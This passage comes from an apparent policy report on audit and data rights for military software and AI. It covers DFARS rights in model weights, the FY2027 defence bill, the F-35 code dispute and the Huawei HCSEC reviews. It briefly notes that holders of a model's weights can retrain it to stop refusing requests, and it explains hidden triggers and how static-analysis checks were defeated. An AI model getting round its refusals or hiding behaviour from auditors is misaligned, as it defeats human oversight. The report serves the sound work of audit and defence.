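DFARS distinguishes computer software from technical data, which is recorded information of a scientific or technical nature. A neural network's weights don't fit either category well. Software includes material that would enable someone to reproduce or recreate a program, which fairly describes weights. But the definition excludes computer databases, and a lawyer could argue that a file of several million numbers is a database.

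Whether the weights count as technical data or software affects what an auditor may do. Privately funded technical data comes with "limited rights", which let government staff use it internally on any number of computers at once but mostly prevent them from sharing it outside government. If the weights are technical data, a government laboratory with suitable software to run them could test the classifier on a hundred machines at once, rather than the one machine allowed if they are software under restricted rights.

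Who paid is even harder to determine for weights than for code. Suppose the commercial model is the reduced classifier that relied on engine heat, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4, and the government pays for further training that changes the weights to w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1. The classifier no longer mistakes the delivery van for a military vehicle, but no separable part of the file belongs to the government, because both numbers result from private and public spending.

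Engineers can avoid some of the problem by storing the changes separately, here as +3 and −3, and they do something similar with many large networks. The government could then hold broad rights in them, but the changes are useless without the original weights, which remain under the commercial licence.

Training images are probably not software, because the definition excludes databases. Whether ordinary photographs of trucks count as "scientific or technical" information is debatable. The government is in a stronger position if it provided the images itself, since it gets unlimited rights in corrections or changes to technical data it furnished. It could argue that the supplier's labels are such changes, and the supplier could reply that they are a new work.

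A buyer should settle these points in the contract rather than leave them to a court. DFARS allows the parties to negotiate a special licence. The contract can list the weights of each release, the training images and labels, and the training code and its settings as separate deliverables. It can also specify who may run the model, on how many computers, and whether they may train it further. The supplier does not have to grant more than the standard rights, so the buyer has the most leverage while other companies are still competing for the contract.

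### Permission to use a model

A contract can give the government broad permission to use an AI system without letting it inspect how the system works. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, drafted such a clause in 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The draft would license the government to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful government purpose.

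Such a licence prevents a supplier from forbidding a lawful use. It does not require the supplier to deliver the source code, weights or training data, and the model can stay on the supplier's servers. If the clause covered the invented drone's remote route planner, the Army could use it to plan any lawful mission and compare thousands of its routes with those of human planners. But auditors would have no right to read the planner's code to find out, for instance, how it handles a missing map.

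The clause could matter to the armed forces because the DFARS rules on noncommercial software do not apply to software the department buys under a Federal Supply Schedule contract, the kind that GSA manages. A defence office that buys AI that way cannot rely on restricted or government-purpose rights, so if it wants to inspect the system, it has to write that into its order.

### The fight over the 2027 defence bill

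Both chambers of Congress tried in 2026 to change the government's default licence. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the change in Section 804 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its version of the annual defence policy law. The section would make government-purpose rights the default, and according to the committee's summary, the bill "shifts burden of proof to contractors to justify restrictions on technical data."

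The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, the chairman's draft of the bill, already included a section on rights in technical data. According to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026), the committee went further with an amendment by Representatives Maggie Goodlander and Pat Harrigan that would also make government-purpose rights the default unless the contractor showed that it needed tighter restrictions. Its supporters mainly wanted troops to be able to repair their own equipment, but it could also help auditors, because an outside reviewer could receive the code without first having to fit one of the exceptions to restricted rights.

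Accounts differ on whether the House default would cover commercial products. Harrigan told the committee that the amendment exempted commercial items. In September the Aerospace Industries Association and 14 other trade groups (2026) wrote in *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* that Section 861 of the House bill would require even commercial suppliers to justify their restrictions before award. They opposed the changes as a threat to private investment. Whether commercial products are covered could determine how the drone's classifier is treated. The Senate default is clearer, since Defense Daily quotes it as covering material "delivered under a contract" for noncommercial products.

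At present, the supplier's claim that it funded the navigation code privately stands unless the government finds reasonable grounds to challenge it. Under the proposals, the government would start with government-purpose rights to the code, and the supplier would have to justify anything narrower. A supplier with complete accounts might still succeed. The change would probably matter most for older code whose records nobody can find any more.

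The Senate default covers only what is "delivered", so it would help an audit only by improving the licence for source code that the contract ordered. A separate proposal, Section 5811 of a Senate amendment, dealt with delivery. According to the trade groups' letter, it would let the government ask a court to compel a contractor to hand over disputed data after the contracting officer's final decision, before the contractor had appealed. That could shorten a dispute over code the contract required, but it would be much better to order the code clearly in the contract.

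Similar proposals had failed the year before. Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA* reported that negotiators removed most of the repair provisions from the final 2026 bill. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the bill kept a requirement for the department to build a digital inventory of its weapon-system technical data. The 2026 Act also required the department to identify where it lacks enough technical data and to negotiate with contractors to fill the gaps. An auditor could at least use the inventory to find out which source code the government already holds.

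On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text that the two chambers had negotiated. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on carrying out the recommendations of the Comptroller General, Congress's chief auditor, about the technical data needed to maintain the F-35 fighter. The section does not address general access to software.

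The text was still a bill on that date. Negotiators removed so much in 2025 that the committees' earlier versions are a poor guide to what contractors will have to do, and a contracting officer should not assume a government-purpose default unless it is in the enacted law. The February 2026 rules apply until a new law changes them, so a department that wants to audit the drone's navigation code has to order the source code and negotiate for any rights beyond restricted rights.

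## Protecting the claims of companies and researchers

A department negotiating for the drone's source code will deal with people who have reasons to refuse. The supplier may regard the code as its most valuable property. A university, a small research firm or the maker of a software library may own other parts of the system, and some of the scientists who developed the classifier may not want it used in a weapon.

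### Why companies resist

Companies usually protect code and weights as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and the law protects it only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can sue someone who leaks its navigation code, but a lawsuit can't undo what competitors have already learned from it. Copyright protects code that a person wrote, but US courts have not settled whether it covers weights, which a training program produces.

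A company can also lose its advantage without a leak, because government-purpose rights let officials give its code to a competitor. The ban on commercial use does little to protect a company whose only customers are governments. Suppose the maker of the invented drone spent $40 million of its own money on software and expects to sell 2,000 drones. It has to recover $20,000 on each one, so a drone that costs $60,000 to build must sell for at least $80,000. A rival that receives the software from the government can bid $70,000 and still make a profit. A company that expects this will charge for the software up front or decide not to write it.

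The trade groups that wrote to Congress in September 2026 made a similar argument. They pointed out that a start-up may owe much of its value to a single technology, and that companies might offer the Pentagon an older or lesser version of a product to protect the best one. An auditor would then have full access to an inferior system. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that contractors would need "clear and convincing evidence" to keep tighter restrictions, and many commercial companies have never had to keep the accounts that could provide it. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) names lost revenue and lost control as industry's main fears.

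For an AI company, the training data may be worth more than the code. Evans and Conroy (2024), who are lawyers for contractors, explain in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* that a government with rights in a good dataset can train a similar model without seeing the supplier's source code. They suggest that companies consider offering only models that do not keep learning in service, or updating their datasets outside the contract. The second precaution could leave an auditor with no claim to the data behind the newest version.

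They also warn that a dataset can count as delivered to the Pentagon when officials use their audit rights to check it for quality or vulnerabilities. A supplier that shows its images to an auditor might therefore accidentally license them to the government. The contract could remove this risk by stating that inspection is not delivery.

### The government's reply and the evidence

Military leaders answer that secrecy makes them dependent on one supplier. Warren and Sheehy (2026), two senators who sponsor repair legislation, collected these leaders' statements in a letter to the armed services committees. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, estimated that relying on a single manufacturer for parts for older aircraft had raised lifetime costs by 30 to 50 percent. The Air Force paid a contractor $900 a page for upgrades to its maintenance manuals. Admiral Stephen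 Koehler of the Pacific Fleet argued that sailors must be able to reconfigure an unmanned system during a fight. His statement is the most relevant to the invented drone, whose crew might need to change how it handles jamming before the supplier could reply to an email.

Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports two examples that General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking officer in the Marine Corps, gave a Senate committee. A control panel for an amphibious vehicle costs $3,040.88 to replace and takes about eight months to repair through a contractor, though a trained Marine could fix it in four hours. A replacement antenna mast can cost $5,644.37 and take more than seven months to arrive, but Marines developed one they can build in ten hours for $10.

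These figures are good evidence of high prices and long waits, but weaker evidence about data rights. The Marines developed their own mast despite the restrictions, and Gering's estimate for the panel assumes they can get an original part. His examples also concern hardware, and he gave them in answer to Warren's questions.

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that the military has limited capacity to oversee the models and data that guide its operations because it mostly rents commercial AI. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Months later, according to media reports cited by Toh and Mullins, the military was still struggling to remove the company's models from mission-critical systems. Access to the code would have solved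 only part of that problem, because engineers who replace a model must also adapt and retest everything built around it.

The best evidence on safety is still the case of the Chinook Mk3 helicopter, whose buyer complained that it could not check the code. An auditor would have the same concern.

There is less evidence that forced sharing drives companies away. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, called an earlier version of the repair legislation "a solution in search of a problem" that would weaken incentives to innovate. In a letter to an industry association that month, Senator Warren dismissed such warnings as "unproven conjectures and self-serving projections". In their September letter, the trade groups did not name a company that had left the defence market over data rights or estimate how many would leave.

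Companies claim that officials could solve many of these problems under existing law, and they have some independent support from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to Military Times (2025), GAO found that officials who ask for more data than they need can greatly increase a programme's cost or deter contractors, while those who ask for too little have trouble maintaining the system later. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) also found that programme staff do not always plan properly for the rights they need. The Pentagon's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the Air Force, which, MeriTalk reported, could not be reasonably sure that it had obtained the rights it intended to buy. Better planning now would not help an auditor examine an older system if officials failed to ask for the necessary rights when they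 bought it.

Much of this dispute is about whether the government may give code to another manufacturer. An auditor needs to read, build and test the code, but does not need to share it with a competitor. A company can reasonably refuse government-purpose rights in navigation software it paid for, but refusing an audit as well is much harder to justify.

### Who owns university research

A professor who writes navigation software with a Pentagon grant usually doesn't own it, and neither does the Pentagon. American universities generally claim their staff's inventions and often claim software written with grant money. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university can keep the patent on an invention made with federal funds, while the government gets a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. Federal grant rules treat copyright similarly, so the university can own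 the code and the government can use it for federal purposes.

In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an invention belongs to its inventor until the inventor assigns it to someone else, even when the federal government funded the work. A careful buyer therefore checks the researchers' employment agreements as well as the grant. Students may own what they wrote if the university did not employ them. A grant may also produce a published paper but no maintained software, and the only working copy of the code may be on the laptop of a student who has since graduated.

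Professors often start companies to develop their work, and the 20-year small-business licence can then apply to part of the code. In the Small Business Technology Transfer programme, the firm must do at least 40 percent of the work and a research institution at least 30 percent, and they must agree in advance how to divide the intellectual property. If a university used a grant to write the code that estimates the drone's position, and a start-up later improved it under this programme, an outside auditor might be free to study the original code but have to qualify under restricted rights to study the improvements.

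### Secrecy and publication

Researchers build their careers on publication, and military work can prevent them from publishing. A US presidential directive of 1985 set a policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and using classification where national security requires control. Once officials classify a result, the researchers can discuss it only with cleared people who need to know it, which usually excludes foreign students in the same laboratory. Independent scientists also can't check the result.

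Unclassified work may still fall under export controls. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that these rules can treat AI algorithms, training data and models as either "software" or "technology". Software can need a licence if someone specially designed or modified it for a controlled item, such as a weapon. Technology can need one if the item requires it to reach its controlled performance. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Researchers could therefore usually publish a general method for recognising objects without a licence, but a model trained to find tanks through a drone's camera might well need one. States interpret these tests differently, and Brockmann notes that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

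These rules also affect who can take part in an audit. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a British engineer might need a licence to inspect the drone's code in Boston. The US exemption for fundamental research depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. Evans and Conroy report that the Pentagon frequently uses a contract provision that prohibits disclosing any information about the contract. A laboratory that accepts this provision without negotiating an exception may lose both the exemption and the ability to publish its findings.

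### Code that the supplier cannot pass on

Almost every modern program contains code from outside the company that sells it. Open-source licences, which let anyone use and change published code, cause an auditor few problems, and some help. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a program built on the licensed code to offer the recipients the source of the whole program. If the drone's maker built such code into its release logic, the government could ask for the source of that logic regardless of the contract's terms on data rights. The maker would not have to publish the source, but many companies ban code under this licence from their products to avoid having to share their own source with recipients.

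Commercial libraries are more difficult. The drone's supplier may have bought a mapping library as a binary, under terms that forbid it to decompile the library or show it to others, and it can't grant the government rights it doesn't have. The trade groups warned Congress that a court order could force a main contractor to hand over a subcontractor's property without permission. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) pointed out that the Senate's version of the defence bill did not address how the new rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors.

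A buyer can require bidders to list components owned by others and to get the owners' consent to an audit before the contract is signed. If an owner refuses, the bidder can replace the component or the auditor can test it from the outside. The choice should depend on what the component does. A closed library that draws the operator's map may be tolerable, but one that calculates whether a drone is inside the permitted area is part of the safety check.

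### Researchers who object to military use

Some researchers worry more about what armed forces do with their work than about who reads it. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, and Google withdrew in 2018. Palantir then took over the contract, as Toh and Mullins recount, so the work continued.

A licence gives researchers little control over military use of their code. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that exclude a field of use, so a scientist who publishes code under an approved licence cannot forbid its use in weapons. Some model licences contain such limits, but the owner can change them. Meta's terms for its Llama models barred military use until November 2024, when the company allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use them. At a university, the institution usually decides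 the licence terms.

A developer's control over a model depends more on who has the weights than on the wording of the licence. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it and may be able to see how people use it. Once a defence ministry has the weights, its engineers can train the model to stop refusing certain requests and run it on a classified network that the developer can't see. A developer worried about this has good reason to let auditors examine the model on the developer's premises without giving them a copy. But the developer could not learn from an audit of the code which missions the model later supported. Somebody outside the chain of command would have to read the logs to find out.

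### Ways to disclose less

In escrow, the supplier deposits its code with a third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to repair a serious fault. Until then, the code stays secret, but the auditor cannot check how the program behaves and may not even know whether the deposit is complete. The deposit can also fall out of date. If the supplier deposited a drone's code in March and updated the drone in June, a release in September would provide outdated code. The contract should therefore require a new deposit with every update, and the escrow agent should try to build the program from each deposit. For a classifier, the deposit should also include the weights, training data and training code. Escrow helps the buyer maintain the system, but it is a poor substitute for an audit before the system enters service.

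A reading room lets reviewers examine code on the supplier's premises without taking a copy away. Microsoft runs secure centres where governments can read the source code of products such as Windows. How useful such a review is depends on the equipment in the room. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need more than 3,300 hours, over a year and a half of full-time work, to read a million lines. Automated tools would speed this up, but the supplier may not allow them. To check that the code matches the binary in the drone, reviewers also need to build the program in the room. They could leave with only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and compare it with the hash of the installed program. If the room holds a classifier, reviewers need to be able to run it.

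Reviewers can also carry secrets out of a reading room in their memories. In 2016 Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted to sell ArcSight, a security program that the Pentagon also used, to Russian agencies, so it let a Russian testing company examine the source code. Hewlett Packard Enterprise insisted that no code had left its premises, but a skilled reviewer can remember a weakness without having a copy of the code. In 2018 Congress passed a law that requires the Pentagon's technology suppliers to disclose such reviews by foreign governments.

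Suppliers can give independent reviewers under confidentiality agreements much fuller access, because they have less to fear from them than from a competitor. Britain used a version of this arrangement for Huawei's telecoms equipment. The buyer, however, can't check the reviewers' work. If they report that a drone cannot release its weapon without authorisation, a defence ministry that can't see the code can't tell whether they looked at the maintenance mode, where technicians might be able to bypass that check. The ministry can reduce this risk by choosing the reviewers itself, writing their questions and asking for a list of what they did not examine. A second team could repeat the most important checks. The agreement should also stop reviewers from working for the supplier's competitors for a few years.

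Under interface-only disclosure, the supplier describes a component's inputs and outputs but keeps its contents secret. Engineers can then connect their own equipment and test the component, but they can't rule out behaviour that their tests never trigger. For example, the navigation program might stop checking the permitted area when one field in a message contains a particular 32-bit number. The field has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that number. Trying every value at 100 a second would take 497 days, whereas someone reading the source code could find the condition in a single line.

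A buyer can combine these arrangements. For the drone's classifier, a neutral test site may work better than the supplier's offices, because the ministry also needs to keep its test images secret. If the supplier saw them, it could train the next version on them, and good test results would then mean very little. At a neutral site, the supplier could bring the weights and the ministry could bring the images, without either having to give the other a copy.

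### The F-35 code

Allied governments have tried and failed to get source code for a weapon they helped pay to develop. Eight countries joined the United States in financing the F-35, a stealth fighter that depends heavily on software. Britain contributed the most of the eight, about $2 billion. It wanted to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American involvement. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain might leave the programme if the United States withheld the necessary software.

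That July the two governments signed a statement of principles meant to give Britain "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. They left the details to classified annexes. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not share the sensitive source code. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) reported that this applied to all allies, including Israel. The United States planned instead to set up a facility to develop the software and send upgrades to everyone who flew the aircraft.

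Defense Industry Daily treated this as a retreat from the 2006 agreement, but the British Ministry of Defence said it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to receive more, in a statement quoted in the December 2009 Reuters story *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. Both accounts could be right if "operational sovereignty" never meant possession of the source code, but outsiders can't tell while the annexes remain secret.

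The United States has not publicly reversed its refusal. Partner countries have some control over mission data, the files the aircraft uses to recognise radars and other threats. Britain and Australia share a laboratory in Florida that prepares these files. In the invented drone, this would be like controlling some of the configuration but not the program that uses it. Israel obtained an American commitment that Israeli electronic warfare equipment would plug into the aircraft, according to *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*, an article reposted on a Finnish defence forum. This interface-only disclosure lets Israel add equipment but not inspect how the aircraft's main software handles it.

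Seventeen years after the refusal, Britain still depends on what Washington decides to share. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) found that the British government had not seen the latest annual US report on the F-35's production and modernisation, which the Pentagon had blocked from publication for the first time in two decades. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) recorded that the share of time in which the aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. GAO has identified a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors among the programme's problems. Access to source code would not fix the parts shortage, so these figures are a better argument against dependence in general than for access to code.

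Even complete access to a weapon's code may not reveal how much control a foreign government has over the weapon. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that Starshield, a military satellite communications system from SpaceX, had stopped working properly above about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted their fast drones. Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, notes that reports differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Elon Musk had imposed the limit. Even a full audit of the drones' code would not have found the limit, because it was not on the drones themselves.

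### Trade agreements

Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from foreign companies. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which took effect in 2018 and now includes Britain, bars its members from requiring access to the code of another member's mass-market software as a condition of its import, sale or use. The ban in the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is not limited to mass-market software and also covers algorithms expressed in source code. Software companies lobbied for such clauses because they feared that governments would require them to disclose their code to enter a market and then pass it to local competitors.

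Neither agreement prevents a defence ministry from asking for code in a contract. Both exclude government procurement from their digital trade rules, and both let a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The source code article in the 2020 agreement between the European Union and Britain also does not apply when a company voluntarily grants access on commercial terms, for instance in a public purchase. A foreign supplier that refuses to show a ministry the drone's code can't rely on these clauses, though export controls or a strong bargaining position may help it refuse.

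The rules are less clear when the government is not the buyer. Volunteers sometimes buy commercial drones for soldiers, and a worried government might order every importer to deposit its flight software with a state laboratory, which would not be procurement. The North American agreement lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure, but an order to all importers would be hard to describe as specific. The government would probably have to rely on the security exception, which is broad but may be awkward to invoke against an ally.

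Support for these clauses has weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting such a clause in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators published in July 2024 contains no rule on source code.

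## Reviewing the code and matching it to the running program

Once a ministry has the right to inspect the hypothetical drone's code, its reviewers have to find the code's flaws and show that the aircraft runs the program they examined. Most large programs are too long to read in full, so reviewers usually list the components first, run automated tools over everything, and then read only the parts that could do the most harm.

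The most detailed public record of such work concerns telephone networks. In November 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over which products they examined. The staff had much more to work with than visitors to a reading room do, including their own tools, copies of operators' networks to test on and, from about 2017, apparently all the source code for the products used in Britain.

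The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. HCSEC staff completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole network designs that year. Recruitment was difficult because security clearance typically took six months and many applicants could not get it. A defence ministry would recruit from the same small pool of candidates.

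### Listing the components

Reviewers can start with the supplier's inventory, but they should compare it with the files that the build actually uses. They can then look up each library and version in public databases of known flaws, which takes little effort.

HCSEC's study of the software in a 4G base station shows why a simple inventory may not be enough. One version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw, in four versions. It also contained 304 partial copies. Huawei cut these to six complete and 17 partial copies in the next major version, but the program still appeared to include code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. An inventory that listed OpenSSL once, with its latest version number, would have omitted the old fragments, and a programmer who updated only the main copy would have missed them.

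### Running automated tools

Static analysis tools follow data through a program without running it. Suppose the drone receives a radio message that contains some text and a number giving the text's length. The navigation program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the text, then copies as many bytes as the number specifies. If an attacker sends the number 200, the extra 136 bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory, perhaps the coordinates of the permitted area. A tool can mark the number as untrusted when it arrives, trace it to the copying instruction, and warn that no line in between compares it with 64.

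Such tools can't be right about every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a program has a given nontrivial behavioural property. Tool designers therefore have to accept some missed flaws, some false alarms or both. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Heartbleed. The best commercial tools were designed to find that class of error, but they missed Heartbleed because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they looked for.

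Programmers can also defeat the tools. Huawei used commercial static analysis extensively, but HCSEC found that its developers had inappropriately suppressed some of the warnings and redefined some safety functions. C's standard `memcpy` function copies a given number of bytes without checking that they will fit. A safer version also takes the size of the destination and blocks copies that are too large. Some of Huawei's code had an instruction that replaced the safer function with plain `memcpy` during the build and discarded the size. Another instruction kept the safer function but gave it the length of the data as the size of the destination. In the drone's case, the program would check whether 200 bytes fit into 200 bytes, so the check would always pass.

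Someone reading the rest of the code would have seen only the safe names. HCSEC therefore also counted the calls in the binary for a circuit board that handles traffic from untrusted networks. Unsafe versions accounted for about 11 percent of the calls to memory-copying functions, 22 percent of the calls to text-copying functions and 9 percent of the calls to text-formatting functions, or roughly 1,200 calls in all. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Reviewers should run their own tools with their own settings, and check the binary as well as the source.

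### Reading the critical parts

In the drone, people should read all the code that can reach the release command, the code that handles messages from outside, and the code that installs updates. They are looking for mistakes that a tool can't recognise because the program is doing exactly what its author wrote. Suppose a programmer adds a test mode to the release logic:

`release = authorised OR test_mode AND inside_area`

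Most programming languages evaluate AND before OR, so the drone will release its weapon wherever it is if an operator has authorised the attack. The area check applies only in test mode. Some tools warn about mixing AND and OR without brackets, but the warning won't show that the area check was supposed to cover every release, which a reviewer would know from reading the requirement.

Individual reviewers miss many flaws. In a 2013 experiment, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and on average they found about a third. If every reviewer had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting a particular flaw, three reviewers would all miss it 30 percent of the time, and six would all miss it 9 percent of the time. Real teams probably do worse, because a flaw that is hard for one person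 to see is often hard for the others.

AI models have made this stage much faster. In August 2025, automated systems built around language models competed in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 that were already there. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review, for 27 years. Another was in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the flaw.

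Models can also waste reviewers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A good rule is to ask the model for an input that triggers each flaw it reports, so that a reviewer can check the flaw by running the program on that input. A ministry would also need a model that it can run on a network cleared for weapons code. It has a strong reason to get one, because an enemy who captures the drone's software can search it for flaws with similar tools.

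### Sorting the findings and confirming the fixes

A large review produces far more findings than anyone can fix at once, so reviewers rank them by how much harm each could do and how easily an attacker could reach it. For example, an overflow in a drone's radio code, which anyone with a transmitter could try to exploit, comes before the same mistake in a program that technicians use over a cable in a locked hangar.

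HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators in 2018. Many were serious but basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The number rose significantly in 2019, partly because the centre had become better at finding them, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it held back the full details of one nationally significant flaw from Huawei so that Britain could protect its networks first. A military buyer would need a similar rule that let it withhold details of a serious flaw from the supplier until it had protected its own systems.

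The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. That is reasonable given how many of them were ordinary mistakes, but some could still have been deliberate, since a competent saboteur would make a flaw look like carelessness. Kroll and colleagues mention unauthorised code in security products from Juniper, an American company, that went unnoticed for years despite significant expert review.

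When a supplier says it has fixed a flaw, reviewers should read the change, try the original attack again and look for the same mistake elsewhere. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off the product's backup protections. The NCSC told the company to rewrite the affected code completely. Huawei rewrote some of it in 2020, and HCSEC examined the code again.

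*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software, even though by the end of 2020 the company had fixed every vulnerability that HCSEC had reported that year. Reviewers can remove flaws one at a time, but if the supplier keeps writing code in the same way, the next version will have new ones.

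### Showing that the binary came from the code

A ministry learns little about its drones from this work if they run a different program from the one reviewed. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. The hackers' tool inserted a back door while the system was turning source code into a binary, so a reviewer of the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered program.

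Reviewers can detect such tampering by building the program themselves and comparing the hashes, or fingerprints, of the two files. If the binaries differ by even one bit, the hashes will almost certainly differ too. But builds often differ even without tampering, because a build tool may write the current time or a folder name into the program, or process files in whatever order the computer lists them. To make a build reproducible, engineers set a fixed date, sort the files and specify the exact version of every tool. An independent team that repeats the build should then get an identical binary.

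Both teams could still be using the same corrupted compiler, the program that translates the source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it builds, and into new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. Reviewers can reduce this risk by using a second, unrelated compiler to rebuild the first one from its source.

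HCSEC first tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011 and failed, because a team at the company's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016. The centre then aimed for "binary equivalence", a looser standard than a reproducible build, under which two binaries may differ as long as reviewers can explain the differences. By the end of 2018 it had succeeded with one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software the operators did not have.

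The main cause was disorder in Huawei's build process. The computers that built the software still held files from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of support and gave different results from the same input. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. For most of the centre's first eight years, its staff could not be confident that the code they reviewed was the code running in British networks.

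| Year | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 1 in total |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 8 in total |
| 2020 | 39 | 24, during the pandemic | 8 during the year |

Eight matched builds were an improvement, but the HCSEC Oversight Board called the work "a bespoke project" and doubted that Huawei could sustain it. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. A drone maker that builds a slightly different program for every customer would create the same extra work.

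In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. American sanctions had forced the company to redesign its products, and the National Cyber Security Centre was concerned that it and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could no longer give enough assurance about some of them. After a decade of review, Britain understood the older equipment well, but much of that knowledge did not apply to products with different parts.

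### Signatures and checks on the device

After reviewers have matched a binary, they need to ensure that technicians install that binary and no other, usually by means of a digital signature. The ministry computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key, and the drone uses the matching public key to check the signature before it runs the program. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not which source code it was built from. SolarWinds, for example, unknowingly signed the program with the back door in it. The drone could therefore require two signatures, one from the supplier and one from the auditors who repeated the build.

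An inspector may also want to check a finished drone. Some devices have a security chip that records the hash of each program as it loads. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. Because the number is new, an altered drone can't replay an old answer.

The method records what the drone loaded at startup, so it can miss changes an attacker makes to the program in memory afterwards. The inspector also has to trust the chip. The method covers only the files its designers included, so if they left out the classifier's weights and the file that defines the permitted area, a drone could pass with an approved binary but an untested network and the wrong boundary.

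The check is quick enough to run on every aircraft, which is better than sampling. If ten drones in a fleet of 200 carried the wrong software, inspectors who checked 20 at random would miss all ten about a third of the time.

### The Army's NGC2 memo

In 2025 the US Army found that it had been using a battlefield system in exercises before anyone had reviewed all its software. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. It said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

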